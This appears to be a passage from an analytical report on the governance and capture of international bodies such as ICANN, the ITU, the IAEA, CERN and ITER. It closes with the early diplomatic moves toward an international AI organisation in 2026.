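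This was improper influence, but not capture. The majority found that ICANN departed from its own policy, and the letter from Washington was probably the main cause. But other governments also objected. The Register (2010) notes that more letters followed the American one, and that just before the final approval the governments' advisory committee told ICANN that none of its members actively supported the domain. The case is also not part of a series of similar ones. Still, the pressure delayed a decision by almost six years, and an applicant with less money might have given up.

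ICANN was especially vulnerable at the time because governments at a UN summit that ended in November 2005 were debating whether it should keep its role at all, and the United States was its strongest defender. By trying to loosen Washington's hold on ICANN, hostile governments probably made its board more reluctant to annoy Washington. The summit left ICANN in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and others can discuss the internet but cannot make binding decisions.

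### The 2012 vote in Dubai

The next attempt to give governments more control came at the ITU. Its members met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how telephone and data networks in different countries connect and how their operators pay each other.

Control of the internet was one reason to want a new treaty, and money was another. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the American network equipment maker Cisco, explain that rich countries used to make more calls to poor countries than they received, and paid fees well above cost for each call. These fees gave poor countries hard currency. The United States opted out of the system in 1997, others followed, and calls began to move onto the internet. Many developing countries therefore hoped new rules would bring back some of the money.

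Delegates from 151 states brought 1,275 proposals. At the end of the first week, Russia, China and six Arab states announced a draft that would have given governments the right to manage internet names, numbers and addresses, which was ICANN's job. The United States, Britain and others resisted, and most of the proposals about the internet were dropped or weakened, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Result |
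|---|---|
| Define the internet in the treaty and let states regulate their "national segment" | Left out; a non-binding resolution on the internet adopted separately |
| Bring internet names and addresses under the treaty | Left out; new provisions cover telephone numbers |
| Add rules on cybersecurity | A general clause on keeping networks secure and robust |
| Add rules on spam | A vague clause on "unsolicited bulk electronic communications" |
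| Give states a right of access to international telecommunication services | Adopted by vote |

The ITU's secretary-general had said the conference would decide by consensus. But late on 12 December the chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim, asked delegates to raise their name plates to give a "sense of the room" on the internet resolution, then declared it adopted. Ermert (2012), in *WCIT Split After Split "Vote" On Internet Governance Resolution*, reported that New Zealand, Sweden and Spain objected. According to the ITU transcript, New Zealand's delegate later asked that a vote against be recorded, and the chair replied that there had been no vote.

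The formal vote, on the right of access, came the next evening. Sudan and Cuba, both under American sanctions, had wanted states to have a right to reach foreign websites. Many Western delegates replied that human rights belong to individuals, not states. After a long debate Iran called for a vote, and its side won 77 to 33, with eight abstentions, according to EDRi's *WCIT*. The chair declared the whole treaty approved. The United States, Britain, Sweden and others then announced that they would not sign.

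Of the 144 states entitled to sign, 89 did, including Russia, China, Brazil and the Arab states. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but also poorer countries such as Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia.

The majority had won the vote but could not make the losing states join the treaty. States that stayed out could keep to the 1988 rules, and they still carried most of the world's internet traffic (CircleID, 2012). The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, said in ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* that the signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those still offline. But the operators of the root zone and the largest networks did not need the ITU's permission to continue as before.

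Pepper and Sharp think the dispute over the access clause did more than any other to split the conference. Many delegations had no time to consult their governments about the clause, and some might have signed given more time. By adopting a clause with uncertain legal effect, the majority lost the chance of a treaty that nearly everyone accepted.

The winning side was a majority, so this was not bloc capture. It does show that a majority can achieve little under one vote per state when the losing side has a good alternative outside the organization. An ITU majority could have changed who ran internet names and addresses only if network operators had also agreed to follow the new manager.

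### How the United States gave up its contract

Pressure on Washington grew in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of American internet surveillance. In October the heads of ICANN and other technical organisations called for ICANN to become more global. In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up its role if internet companies, engineers, users and governments could agree on a replacement.

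NTIA attached conditions to the offer, including that it would not accept a plan led by governments or an intergovernmental organisation, which ruled out the ITU. The United States was prepared to give up its control, but it first used that control to choose what kind of body would succeed it.

After two years of negotiation, ICANN sent the US government an agreed plan in March 2016, and NTIA approved it in June. Some Republicans in Congress, led by Senator Ted Cruz, argued that the plan would help Russia and China censor the internet. Four US states sued to stop the handover, but on 30 September, hours before the contract expired, a federal judge in Texas refused to block it.

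ICANN then moved the day-to-day work on the root zone to an affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers. The affiliate checks requested changes, and Verisign makes them under a contract with ICANN, without needing authorisation from any government.

The old contract had also given ICANN a reason to behave, because the US government could have awarded the work to someone else. To replace that threat, the plan gave new powers to an "empowered community" of five groups. One represents the registries that hand out internet addresses, one the managers of country domains such as .fr, one the bodies that make policy for domains such as .com, one individual users, and one governments. Together they can:

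- reject ICANN's budget, its strategic plan or an ordinary change to its bylaws
- approve or refuse changes to its most important bylaws
- remove individual directors or the whole board.

Four of the five groups must agree to reject a budget or remove the whole board, so the governments' committee cannot force or block either decision alone. But any two groups can block a decision by withholding their support, so these powers are much better suited to an emergency than to correcting a run of smaller errors.

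Governments also kept their right to advise ICANN's board. If their committee gives advice without any member formally objecting, the board can reject it only if 60% of its directors vote to do so. Any single government, such as Russia or the United States, can remove that requirement by objecting, but it cannot dictate what ICANN does.

The plan also made the rulings of independent review panels binding, which they had not been in the .xxx case. An applicant in ICM's position would no longer depend on the board's willingness to accept a ruling against it.

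Alexander writes that the handover "defanged" the charge that Washington controlled the internet. Alexander was the official who managed the handover and has an interest in calling it a success, but it did end Washington's power to veto individual entries. ICANN has since joined the ITU's development arm as a non-voting member.

### What stayed under American law

ICANN and its affiliate remained California corporations, so they can be sued in American courts and have to follow American sanctions. ICANN may need a licence from the US Treasury before doing business with a company in a sanctioned country. Congress could also pass a law that ICANN would have to obey.

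Victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran, Syria and North Korea asked American courts to make ICANN hand over those countries' domains. In August 2016 a federal appeals court refused, mainly because a transfer could harm the many people who relied on the domains and on the wider system. The US government had supported ICANN. The ruling protected all three countries, but it depended on American judges, and a different court or administration might have taken another view.

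After the handover, a working group at ICANN studied these problems. It recommended that ICANN seek a general licence from the Treasury so it wouldn't need separate permission for each case. Brazil dissented because the recommendations left ICANN subject to American courts and lawmakers. The complaint was fair, since ending the contract had removed one government department from the process but American law still governed ICANN.

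### The .org sale and Ukraine's request

In November 2019 the Internet Society, an American non-profit that supports the open internet, agreed to sell the organisation that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Many charities with .org addresses feared higher prices and weaker protection against censorship. ICANN had a contract with the organisation being sold and could withhold its consent to the sale.

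Xavier Becerra, California's attorney general, wrote to ICANN on 15 April 2020 urging it to reject the deal. His office supervises Californian non-profits, and he warned that it would take whatever action it thought necessary to protect the public. ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April, citing the change from a non-profit to a for-profit owner and the $360 million of debt that the deal would have placed on the registry.

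The letter came from the official with the most direct legal power over ICANN, 15 days before the vote. The board might have refused without it, since it had already delayed the decision while it sought more information. Still, a politician elected by Californians may have influenced a decision about some ten million names belonging to people all over the world.

Becerra's intervention doesn't amount to capture, because it was a single case and matched what many .org users wanted. It also suggests that host-state control can do some good. If ICANN had been immune from local law, as most intergovernmental bodies are, the opponents would have lacked one of their most powerful allies.

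On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains, including .ru, and to shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused within days. He said that ICANN had to stay neutral and that, under its policies, it could not disconnect a country's domain on its own.

There was also a practical case for refusing. Removing .ru would have cut ordinary Russians off from websites critical of the war. Russia already had a law providing for a national domain name system, and the removal would have given other governments a strong reason to build their own.

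The refusal suggests that ICANN would resist a request from a sympathetic country at war. It is weaker evidence about whether ICANN could resist the United States, because Washington did not publicly support the request. In April the US Treasury licensed many ordinary internet services to continue in Russia despite its sanctions. ICANN has not yet faced an American order to remove a rival's domain, which would be a harder test.

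### Capture by the domain industry

Like governments, the companies that run and sell domains have reasons to steer ICANN. They supply most of its income and have votes in making its rules. In the body that writes policy for domains such as .com, they form one of two houses, and new policies generally need support in both. An industry that ICANN is supposed to oversee can therefore block many of the rules that would bind it.

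In June 2011 ICANN's board approved a large expansion of top-level domains, which later drew 1,930 applications at $185,000 each, or about $357 million in fees. The board's chair left soon after the vote to head a company that planned to apply for new domains. ICANN then introduced a waiting period for directors who want to join an applicant whose domain they have approved. ICANN's mandate included increasing competition, so the expansion is weak evidence of capture, but the chair's move made the decision look worse.

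ICANN's pricing decisions are a stronger case. In June 2019 ICANN removed the limit on what the .org registry could charge, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed this. Namecheap, which sells domain names, challenged the decision, and in December 2022 an independent panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws in how it made the decision. In 2020 ICANN agreed to let Verisign raise .com prices by up to 7% a year in four of every six years. At about the same time, Verisign agreed to give ICANN $20 million over five years for work on security.

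ICANN repeatedly favoured registries on prices over the objections of most public commenters, though commenters may differ from the average domain name owner. These decisions come closer to capture than anything the US government is known to have done in the .xxx case, although the beneficiary is an industry, not a state. ICANN said that regulating prices was not its job, and the US government had already agreed to the same .com increases in 2018. The industry also does not always win, since ICANN blocked the sale of .org.

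### New IP and the dispute in Doha

The ITU continued to attract governments that wanted a larger role for states. In September 2019, under Houlin Zhao, the union received a plan for new internet protocols, known as "New IP", from Huawei, two Chinese state-owned telecoms companies and China's industry ministry. Its backers argued that the existing rules for sending data could not support future uses such as holographic calls. Critics feared that governments could use the new design to identify users and cut them off.

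The Internet Engineering Task Force, the open group of engineers that develops the current rules, replied that it saw no need to start again and that the existing technology could evolve. The plan failed to win consensus in the ITU's study groups in 2020. Critics have since seen some of the plan's ideas in Chinese proposals under other names, such as "IPv6+". Even if the ITU had adopted the plan, network operators could have ignored it, because the ITU's technical standards are voluntary.

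Supporters of a larger role can also work through the ITU's resolutions. A change to its constitution, which sets out its purposes, needs two-thirds of the delegations with a right to vote. That would be 120 if all 179 delegations at the conference in Doha in November 2026 had that right. A resolution needs only a majority of those voting. Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) describes how the union has expanded its work on the internet since 1998, while members have continued to disagree about its proper role. (The Internet Society is an interested party, since it gets much of its money from .org and wants ICANN and the engineers to keep their jobs.)

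Several governments went to Doha with plans that could have enlarged the ITU's role. The RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet telecoms authorities, reported that in January the administrations of Belarus and Tajikistan and Russian telecoms companies made proposals on revising the 1988 and 2012 regulations and calling another conference like the one in Dubai. Two days before the Doha meeting opened, African countries filed an amendment on how to review the regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* (2026). China proposed changes to a resolution on governments' role in managing domain names in non-Latin scripts, but the public register did not show whether China wanted to expand or reduce that role.

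The United States also wanted to narrow the ITU's mandate on artificial intelligence. In 2022 it had joined Canada and European governments in proposing the union's first resolution of this kind on AI. In 2026 it proposed changes to that resolution that would have barred the union from work supporting AI governance, according to *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution* (Rutkowski, 2026), an opinion piece that opposed the idea. African, Arab, European and Australian proposals, and a joint one from China, India and Vietnam, called for more modest changes.

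The conference agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI, with priorities that include technical standards for security and interoperability, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026). This suggests the United States did not get everything it wanted, even with an American as secretary-general. But a body can write technical standards without governing AI more broadly, so the United States may still have won some limits on the ITU's mandate.

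Of the 179 participating states, 158 signed the final documents, a much larger share than in Dubai. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that the closing announcement did not explain what happened to the proposals on internet governance, and that only authorised ITU users could open the provisional texts. Alexander thinks open battles over the internet are fading. The large number of signatures fits that view, but it could also mean that delegates agreed on wording vague enough for each side to interpret differently.

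### Why the IAEA went to Vienna

The IAEA's founders had to deal with host-state control from the start. A headquarters in the United States would have given Washington power over visas, courts and police. A headquarters in the Soviet Union would have been even less acceptable to the West.

Austria was a convenient host. American, Soviet, British and French troops had occupied it after the Second World War and left only in 1955, when it declared permanent neutrality. Vienna was close to the border between the two blocs, and Austria was too small to have much hope of running the agency. It also wanted international organisations in its capital, partly to make its new independence more secure.

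The IAEA signed its headquarters agreement with Austria on 11 December 1957, according to the University of Vienna. Austrian officials may not enter the agency's offices without the director general's consent, and Austrian courts cannot hear a case against the agency unless it waives its immunity. Austria must also let delegates in, whatever its relations with their governments. The people who sued in American courts over Iran's domain could not have used an Austrian court in the same way against the IAEA.

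Immunity also keeps out courts and officials who might correct the body's mistakes. No Austrian equivalent of California's attorney general can stop a bad decision by the IAEA. A body with this protection therefore needs its own independent tribunal.

A written agreement is also less reliable when the host is a great power. A treaty requires the United States to let people reach the United Nations in New York, but in 1988 it refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. The General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that he could speak. The UN could do this because it already had offices there. A body whose computers or laboratories were all in one country could not move so easily.

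Neutral ground does little to stop spying. American officials had transcripts of Mohamed ElBaradei's calls even though he worked in Vienna. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught and expelled four Russian military intelligence officers whose car, parked beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, held equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The OPCW was lucky that its host could catch them, but its security depends on the police and intelligence services of a NATO member, which Russia has little reason to regard as neutral.

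Agreeing on a seat can be difficult even when nobody fears capture. ITER's members were deadlocked from December 2003 to June 2005 over whether to build in France or Japan. The United States and South Korea backed Japan, while Russia and China backed France. The host would gain lucrative construction contracts and expertise. Europe got the site, but had to offer Japan a larger share of the contracts and senior jobs than Japan's contribution would have earned, and money for research facilities in Japan.

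## Preparing for war, withdrawal and deadlock between members

The European Union, ITER's host, has imposed heavy sanctions on Russia since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, yet Russia remains a full member of the project and still sends parts to France. CERN, which European governments run, ended its cooperation with Russian institutes on 30 November 2024.

A coalition that can expel its opponents can capture a body without changing its voting rules. But if members cannot expel anyone, they may have to keep working with a state whose army is attacking another member.

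### How CERN ended its cooperation with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and its institutes took part under a five-year cooperation agreement. Such agreements renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' written notice, according to CERN (2023).

On 8 March 2022 CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. Later that month it suspended joint committees and stopped accepting newcomers from Russian institutes, as CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) records. In December 2023 the council decided to let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024. It did not have to expel anyone or break a contract, and the laboratory had almost a year to prepare.

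About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). About 90 people found posts with institutes in Europe or the United States and could stay. Some had signed statements against the Russian government and would have been in danger at home. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, but they kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

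CERN and its partners also had to replace the 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, about 0.2% of CERN's budget, that Russia had been due to pay towards running the experiments. They had to find another 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment elsewhere over several years. CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, thought other teams had taken over most of the Russians' work, though he expected some of the science to suffer.

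The council treated the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, in Dubna near Moscow, differently. Several hundred of the 1,000 scientists belonged to the institute. It is legally an international organisation with 16 member countries, but nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees come from Russia. Its own agreement with CERN ran until January 2025, so any notice had to be given by mid-2024.

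At the end of June, a motion to exclude the institute fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Swissinfo reported that many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed it, so the abstentions must have decided the result. The agreement then continued for another five years under the renewal clause. If an agreement renews by default, governments that would rather not take a side help to extend it.

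Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's main experiments, objected that the Dubna institute collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes under Western sanctions. Hannes Jung, a retired physicist from the German laboratory DESY, welcomed the decision because it kept a channel open. But CERN allows no new joint projects with Dubna, and only scientists already working on existing ones can take part, so the link will produce less research each year while still attracting criticism.

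### Why Russia stayed in ITER

ITER has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. Creating one would require amending the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), and all seven parties, including Russia, would have to ratify the amendment. Members are supposed to settle disputes by consultation and mediation, and they can go to arbitration only if both sides agree.

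Leaving is possible but unattractive. No party could give notice of withdrawal in the first ten years, which ended in October 2017, and the EU, as host, may never do so. A member that leaves still owes its full share of the construction cost and, if the reactor is already running, its share of the dismantling cost.

Anatoly Krasilnikov, head of Russia's ITER centre, said in TASS's *Nobody can expel Russia from ITER, expert clarifies* that these duties would make it "silly" to leave. He noted that the United States had once quit the project and returned. It did so before the 2006 agreement, so it did not face these duties. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed in July 2025 that Europe could not exclude Russia, according to the KSE Institute (2025).

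Because members contribute mostly parts rather than money, ITER also depends on components from Russia. Russia was responsible for one of the reactor's six giant ring-shaped magnets, panels for its inner wall and some of the devices that heat the plasma. Teodorescu Måwe (2025), a member of the European Parliament, called Russia's membership deeply problematic in the parliamentary question *Russia’s involvement in ITER*, but accepted that excluding any party would endanger the whole project.

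The legal obstacle alone would probably have kept Russia in. Even an ordinary expulsion clause might not have helped, because China and India have not joined the Western sanctions and would have had little reason to use it. Dependence on Russian parts better explains why the Europeans did not look harder for a way round the treaty. CERN could replace a non-member's small contribution over several years, whereas ITER would have lost one of the seven partners building a single machine.

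In April 2024 the European Parliament's *Discharge 2022* (2024) warned that this dependence carried a "high risk of delays and higher costs" because Russia still owed ITER components and money. Sanctions had already disrupted transport. The magnet was due to leave St Petersburg in May 2022, but ITER struggled to find a ship and the magnet did not sail until November, according to Science|Business. Deliveries by land ran a few weeks late.

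The damage so far looks modest. Engineers did not need the magnet for several years, and by late 2026 assembly of the reactor's core was ahead of the 2024 schedule.

Russia has also kept its veto. Britain dropped out of ITER after leaving the EU, and Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* noted in 2023 that every founding member, including Russia, would have to agree to any new British link. Switzerland avoided that problem in January 2026 by rejoining through the EU's purchasing agency for ITER, a route the original agreement allowed.

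ITER has gone further than the treaty requires. In June 2026 its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, spoke at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum (ITER, 2026). He also signed a new research agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a leading Russian nuclear laboratory, and received an honorary doctorate from it, according to ITER (2026). Russia's science minister toured the site in July and called the project "a unique space of trust" (ITER, 2026).

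The treaty requires ITER to treat Russia as a member, but it does not require the director-general to sign new agreements in St Petersburg. Barabaschi may have judged that friendly relations would keep the remaining parts coming. If so, Russia's position as a supplier has earned it more goodwill than its vote alone would have.

### Members that left or lost their votes

In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA safeguards. In September 1982 a narrow majority of the agency's General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, so its delegates could not take part in the session. The American delegation walked out, and the United States, the agency's largest contributor, suspended its participation in the agency.

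Formally suspending a member's rights would have required a recommendation from the board and a two-thirds vote in the conference, and Israel's opponents had neither. They got part of the same result with a simple majority by challenging the Israeli delegates' credentials.

Congress then barred payments to the agency until the agency certified that Israel could take part fully. The director general, Hans Blix, gave that assurance in February 1983, and the United States returned after about five months. Congress has included a similar condition in many later funding laws.

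This was heavy financial pressure on behalf of an ally, and it worked. It fell short of capture because the members were almost evenly divided and the assurance restored a right that Israel still had under the Statute. But a smaller contributor could not have forced the agency to respond if an ally had lost its seat.

North Korea left the IAEA on 13 June 1994, three days after the board cut off most technical assistance to the country for obstructing inspections. The departure took effect at once because the Statute has no waiting period. The agency replied that its inspection rights came from a separate safeguards agreement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea had not left. Inspectors stayed at the country's main nuclear site, and after North Korea made a deal with the United States that October, they monitored a freeze there until North Korea expelled them in December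 2002.

Because membership was separate from inspection, the agency still had a legal claim to inspect after North Korea left, though access depended on North Korea's consent. The non-proliferation treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. When it withdrew in January 2003, it argued that only that one day remained. A charter can prevent this by requiring a state that withdraws its notice to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

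The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the OPCW's members to expel a state, so they can only restrict its rights. In April 2021 they suspended the vote of Syria, which was accused of deceiving the organisation. Syria still had to declare its weapons and accept inspectors, whereas expulsion would have released it from those obligations.

Suspension also differs from what happened to Russia, which lost its seat on the OPCW's council in an election. Russia still votes in the conference of all members, and nobody had to prove a breach to keep it off the council.

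Since January 2025 the United States has left, or said it will leave, dozens of international bodies. It left the World Health Organization in January 2026 without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. Earlier that month President Trump had ordered withdrawal from 66 other organisations, none of them among the six bodies compared here. In autumn 2026 the United States was still sponsoring resolutions at the IAEA, and an American had just won a second term as head of the ITU.

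As Stone's theory would predict, the bodies that the United States stayed in do work it wants done, such as inspecting Iran or protecting satellite frequencies. This gives little assurance that it would stay in an organisation whose work a future American government valued less.

### How vetoes and exit clauses replace each other

Small states also think about leaving when they decide whether to join. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that powerful founders offer weaker ones two safeguards. A veto lets a state block decisions that would hurt it. An exit clause lets it leave if it is outvoted, which may lead the majority to compromise beforehand.

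If a veto and a right to withdraw protect against the same danger, a state with one should need the other less. Consistent with this, exit clauses appear in 41% of the charters that require unanimity, 57% of those with equal votes and majority decisions, and 77% of those that give some members more votes than others.

At the IMF, for example, smaller countries feared that the big shareholders would later use their greater voting power to change policy against them, so the fund's designers gave every member the right to leave. A State Department adviser wrote at the time that this right "acts as a brake" on the larger powers.

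Other features of the organisations might account for some of this correlation. For instance, the founders of the small organisations and security bodies that favour unanimity may have had separate reasons for wanting members to stay. Two-fifths of the unanimous bodies have an exit clause anyway. ITER is one of them, but its clause leaves a departing member with so many costs that the veto is much more useful as protection.

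A state may be able to leave a treaty that has no exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the parties meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, normally with a year's notice. The World Health Organization's constitution has no exit clause, but the United States reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948 and eventually used it.

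An exit threat also gives some states much more leverage than others. The IAEA's board would regret a threat by Portugal to leave, but a threat by the United States would force the agency to plan for losing a quarter of its dues. An exit clause that the founders wrote to reassure small members can therefore strengthen the largest one. Daßler and colleagues recognise this when they describe declining powers using vetoes and exits to extort concessions. They suggest special penalties for powerful members that leave, but such a member may refuse to pay them.

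In their comparison, vetoes and exit clauses were more likely where the founders were more unequal in power, so founders can have good reason to write safeguards even if they are not rivals.

### The search for a UN secretary-general

The five rival powers with vetoes at the United Nations have been using them against candidates for secretary-general that others support. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The Security Council has to recommend a successor to the General Assembly, and a candidate needs nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026).

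The council tests support in secret straw polls. Since 16 October it has given the permanent members red ballots, so everyone can see how many of them object to a candidate but not which ones. The table compares that first poll with the tenth, on 30 November, using leaked results from two Associated Press reports published by ABC News, *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026) and *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

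| Candidate | For, 30 November | Against, 30 November | Permanent members against, 16 October | Permanent members against, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | Not yet a candidate | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

Nine members supported Grynspan on 16 October, which would have been enough without the veto. Six weeks later she had eleven supporters, but the same number of permanent members opposed her. Nusseibeh has come closest to avoiding a veto. Three permanent members objected on 20 November, but only one did ten days later.

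By 4 December the council still had not chosen anyone. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said it might have to make "contingency plans", and some diplomats thought an under-secretary-general could act as caretaker. The UN had not said what would happen if the post fell vacant.

Grossi has been suspected of picking a Russian for a senior IAEA post to win Moscow's support. More permanent members opposed him after he announced the choice than had in mid-October. This weakens the suspicion but doesn't disprove it, because the ballot was secret and Russia may not have been among them.

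This is deadlock, since a member can use its veto to block a candidate but not to install one. Vetoes may still affect who eventually gets the job. Any candidate with a record of standing up to one of the five powers is likely to be vetoed, so the process favours people whom all five expect to find manageable.

UN members have deadlocked over the choice of secretary-general before. In 1981 China kept vetoing Kurt Waldheim and the United States kept blocking Salim Ahmed Salim, until both candidates stood aside and the Security Council agreed on Javier Pérez de Cuéllar in December. In 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie because he had supported the UN's war in Korea. The General Assembly extended his term anyway, but the Soviet bloc refused to recognise him as secretary-general, and he announced his resignation in 1952.

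Lie's extension kept the office occupied, but it was improvised, and the Soviet Union considered it illegal. If the founders had agreed on a caretaker rule in 1945, the Soviet Union would have found it harder to claim that the majority had cheated.

### Choosing the rules for a breakdown

The charters of the five bodies with member states deal with departure and exclusion very differently.

| Body | How a member leaves | What it still owes | How the others can exclude it |
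|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Written notice, with no waiting period | That year's dues and its commitments on agency projects | Suspend its rights by two-thirds, if the board recommends it |
| OPCW | 90 days' notice, citing extraordinary events | Its duties under other international law, such as the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons | Suspend its rights, but not end its membership |
| CERN | Notice, effective at the end of the next financial year | Its dues until then | Expel it by two-thirds of all members, for failing in its essential duties |
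| ITER | As at CERN, but the host may not leave | Its full share of construction, and of dismantling if the reactor is running | No procedure |
| ITU | One year's notice | Its dues until then | No expulsion, though large debts cost it its vote |

A long notice period gives the other members time to replace the departing member's money, staff and parts, and gives its government time to change its mind. It also leaves a possibly hostile member inside for a year or more, with a vote and access to documents. The EU partly addresses this by excluding a departing country from the other members' discussions of its exit. An inspectorate could go further and suspend the member's access to sensitive files as soon as it gives notice, while continuing to inspect it.

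An agreement can easily include duties that continue after a member leaves, but they are hard to enforce. ITER's agreement obliges a departing member to finish paying for construction, but the others could not force it to deliver parts such as magnets. They would have more protection if members delivered the most important parts early, paid deposits, or shared their designs so that someone else could make the parts. Each of these measures requires members to trust the body with more at the start, when rivals are least willing to do so.

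The rules on suspension have to specify which rights a member loses and how many votes it takes. A simple majority makes it too easy for an alliance to silence its opponents, and unanimity lets the accused state protect itself. Requiring two-thirds of all members would have protected Bustani in 2002, but it would also have protected Syria in 2021, when the 87 states that voted for suspension were only 45% of the membership. Whatever the threshold, a charter should limit credential checks to whether a government really sent the delegates. Otherwise a simple majority can shut out a member by rejecting its delegates' credentials, as Israel's opponents did in 1982.

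Members also need to know the default, meaning what happens if they cannot decide. A member that prefers the default can get it by delaying, so the choice of default shifts bargaining power before anyone votes. At CERN the default kept the link with Dubna, and at the OPCW it favours the member requesting a challenge inspection. If the EU does not agree on a budget in time, it can spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, which keeps salaries paid but makes it hard to start anything new.

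A default for decisions works badly if it doesn't also cover the appointment of the people who make them. Since 1995, a World Trade Organization ruling in a dispute has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But members still had to appoint the appeal judges by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal. The appeals court now has no judges, so a government that loses can often stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing.

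## Writing the rules of an international AI body

By December 2026 governments were discussing international rules for AI in several places. The United States and China had begun a dialogue, the UN secretary-general had called for a global framework, some countries and companies had signed a declaration in Paris, and China had founded its own organisation. There is not yet a body that includes both the United States and China and can make binding decisions on AI, so the founders of one could still choose nearly all of its rules.

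### Who the founders might be

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue while President Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails. In late September they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

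Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

These talks involve the right pair of rivals, but they have no charter, votes or staff. They could take many years to produce a body that has them, as the American-Soviet talks on chemical weapons did.

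On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). As reported, his proposal does not specify who would vote, who would lead the oversight or where it would be based. His term ends on 31 December, so someone else will have to pursue it.

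In an August 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue. Neither can bind anyone, and a draft of the resolution, *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (United Nations, 2025), limits both to non-military AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger system built around the UN. The report comes from the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, and its contributors include Alibaba and Tencent as well as European academics.

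A UN framework could have both rivals among its founders, but "UN-centred" could mean centred on the General Assembly or on the Security Council. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, where China and its partners could hope to build a majority, as the winning side did at the ITU's Dubai conference. The United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

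China has gone furthest towards a permanent body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July, CCTV (2026) reported. By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the treaty, according to Xinhua. The United States and India are not members, as Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* notes.

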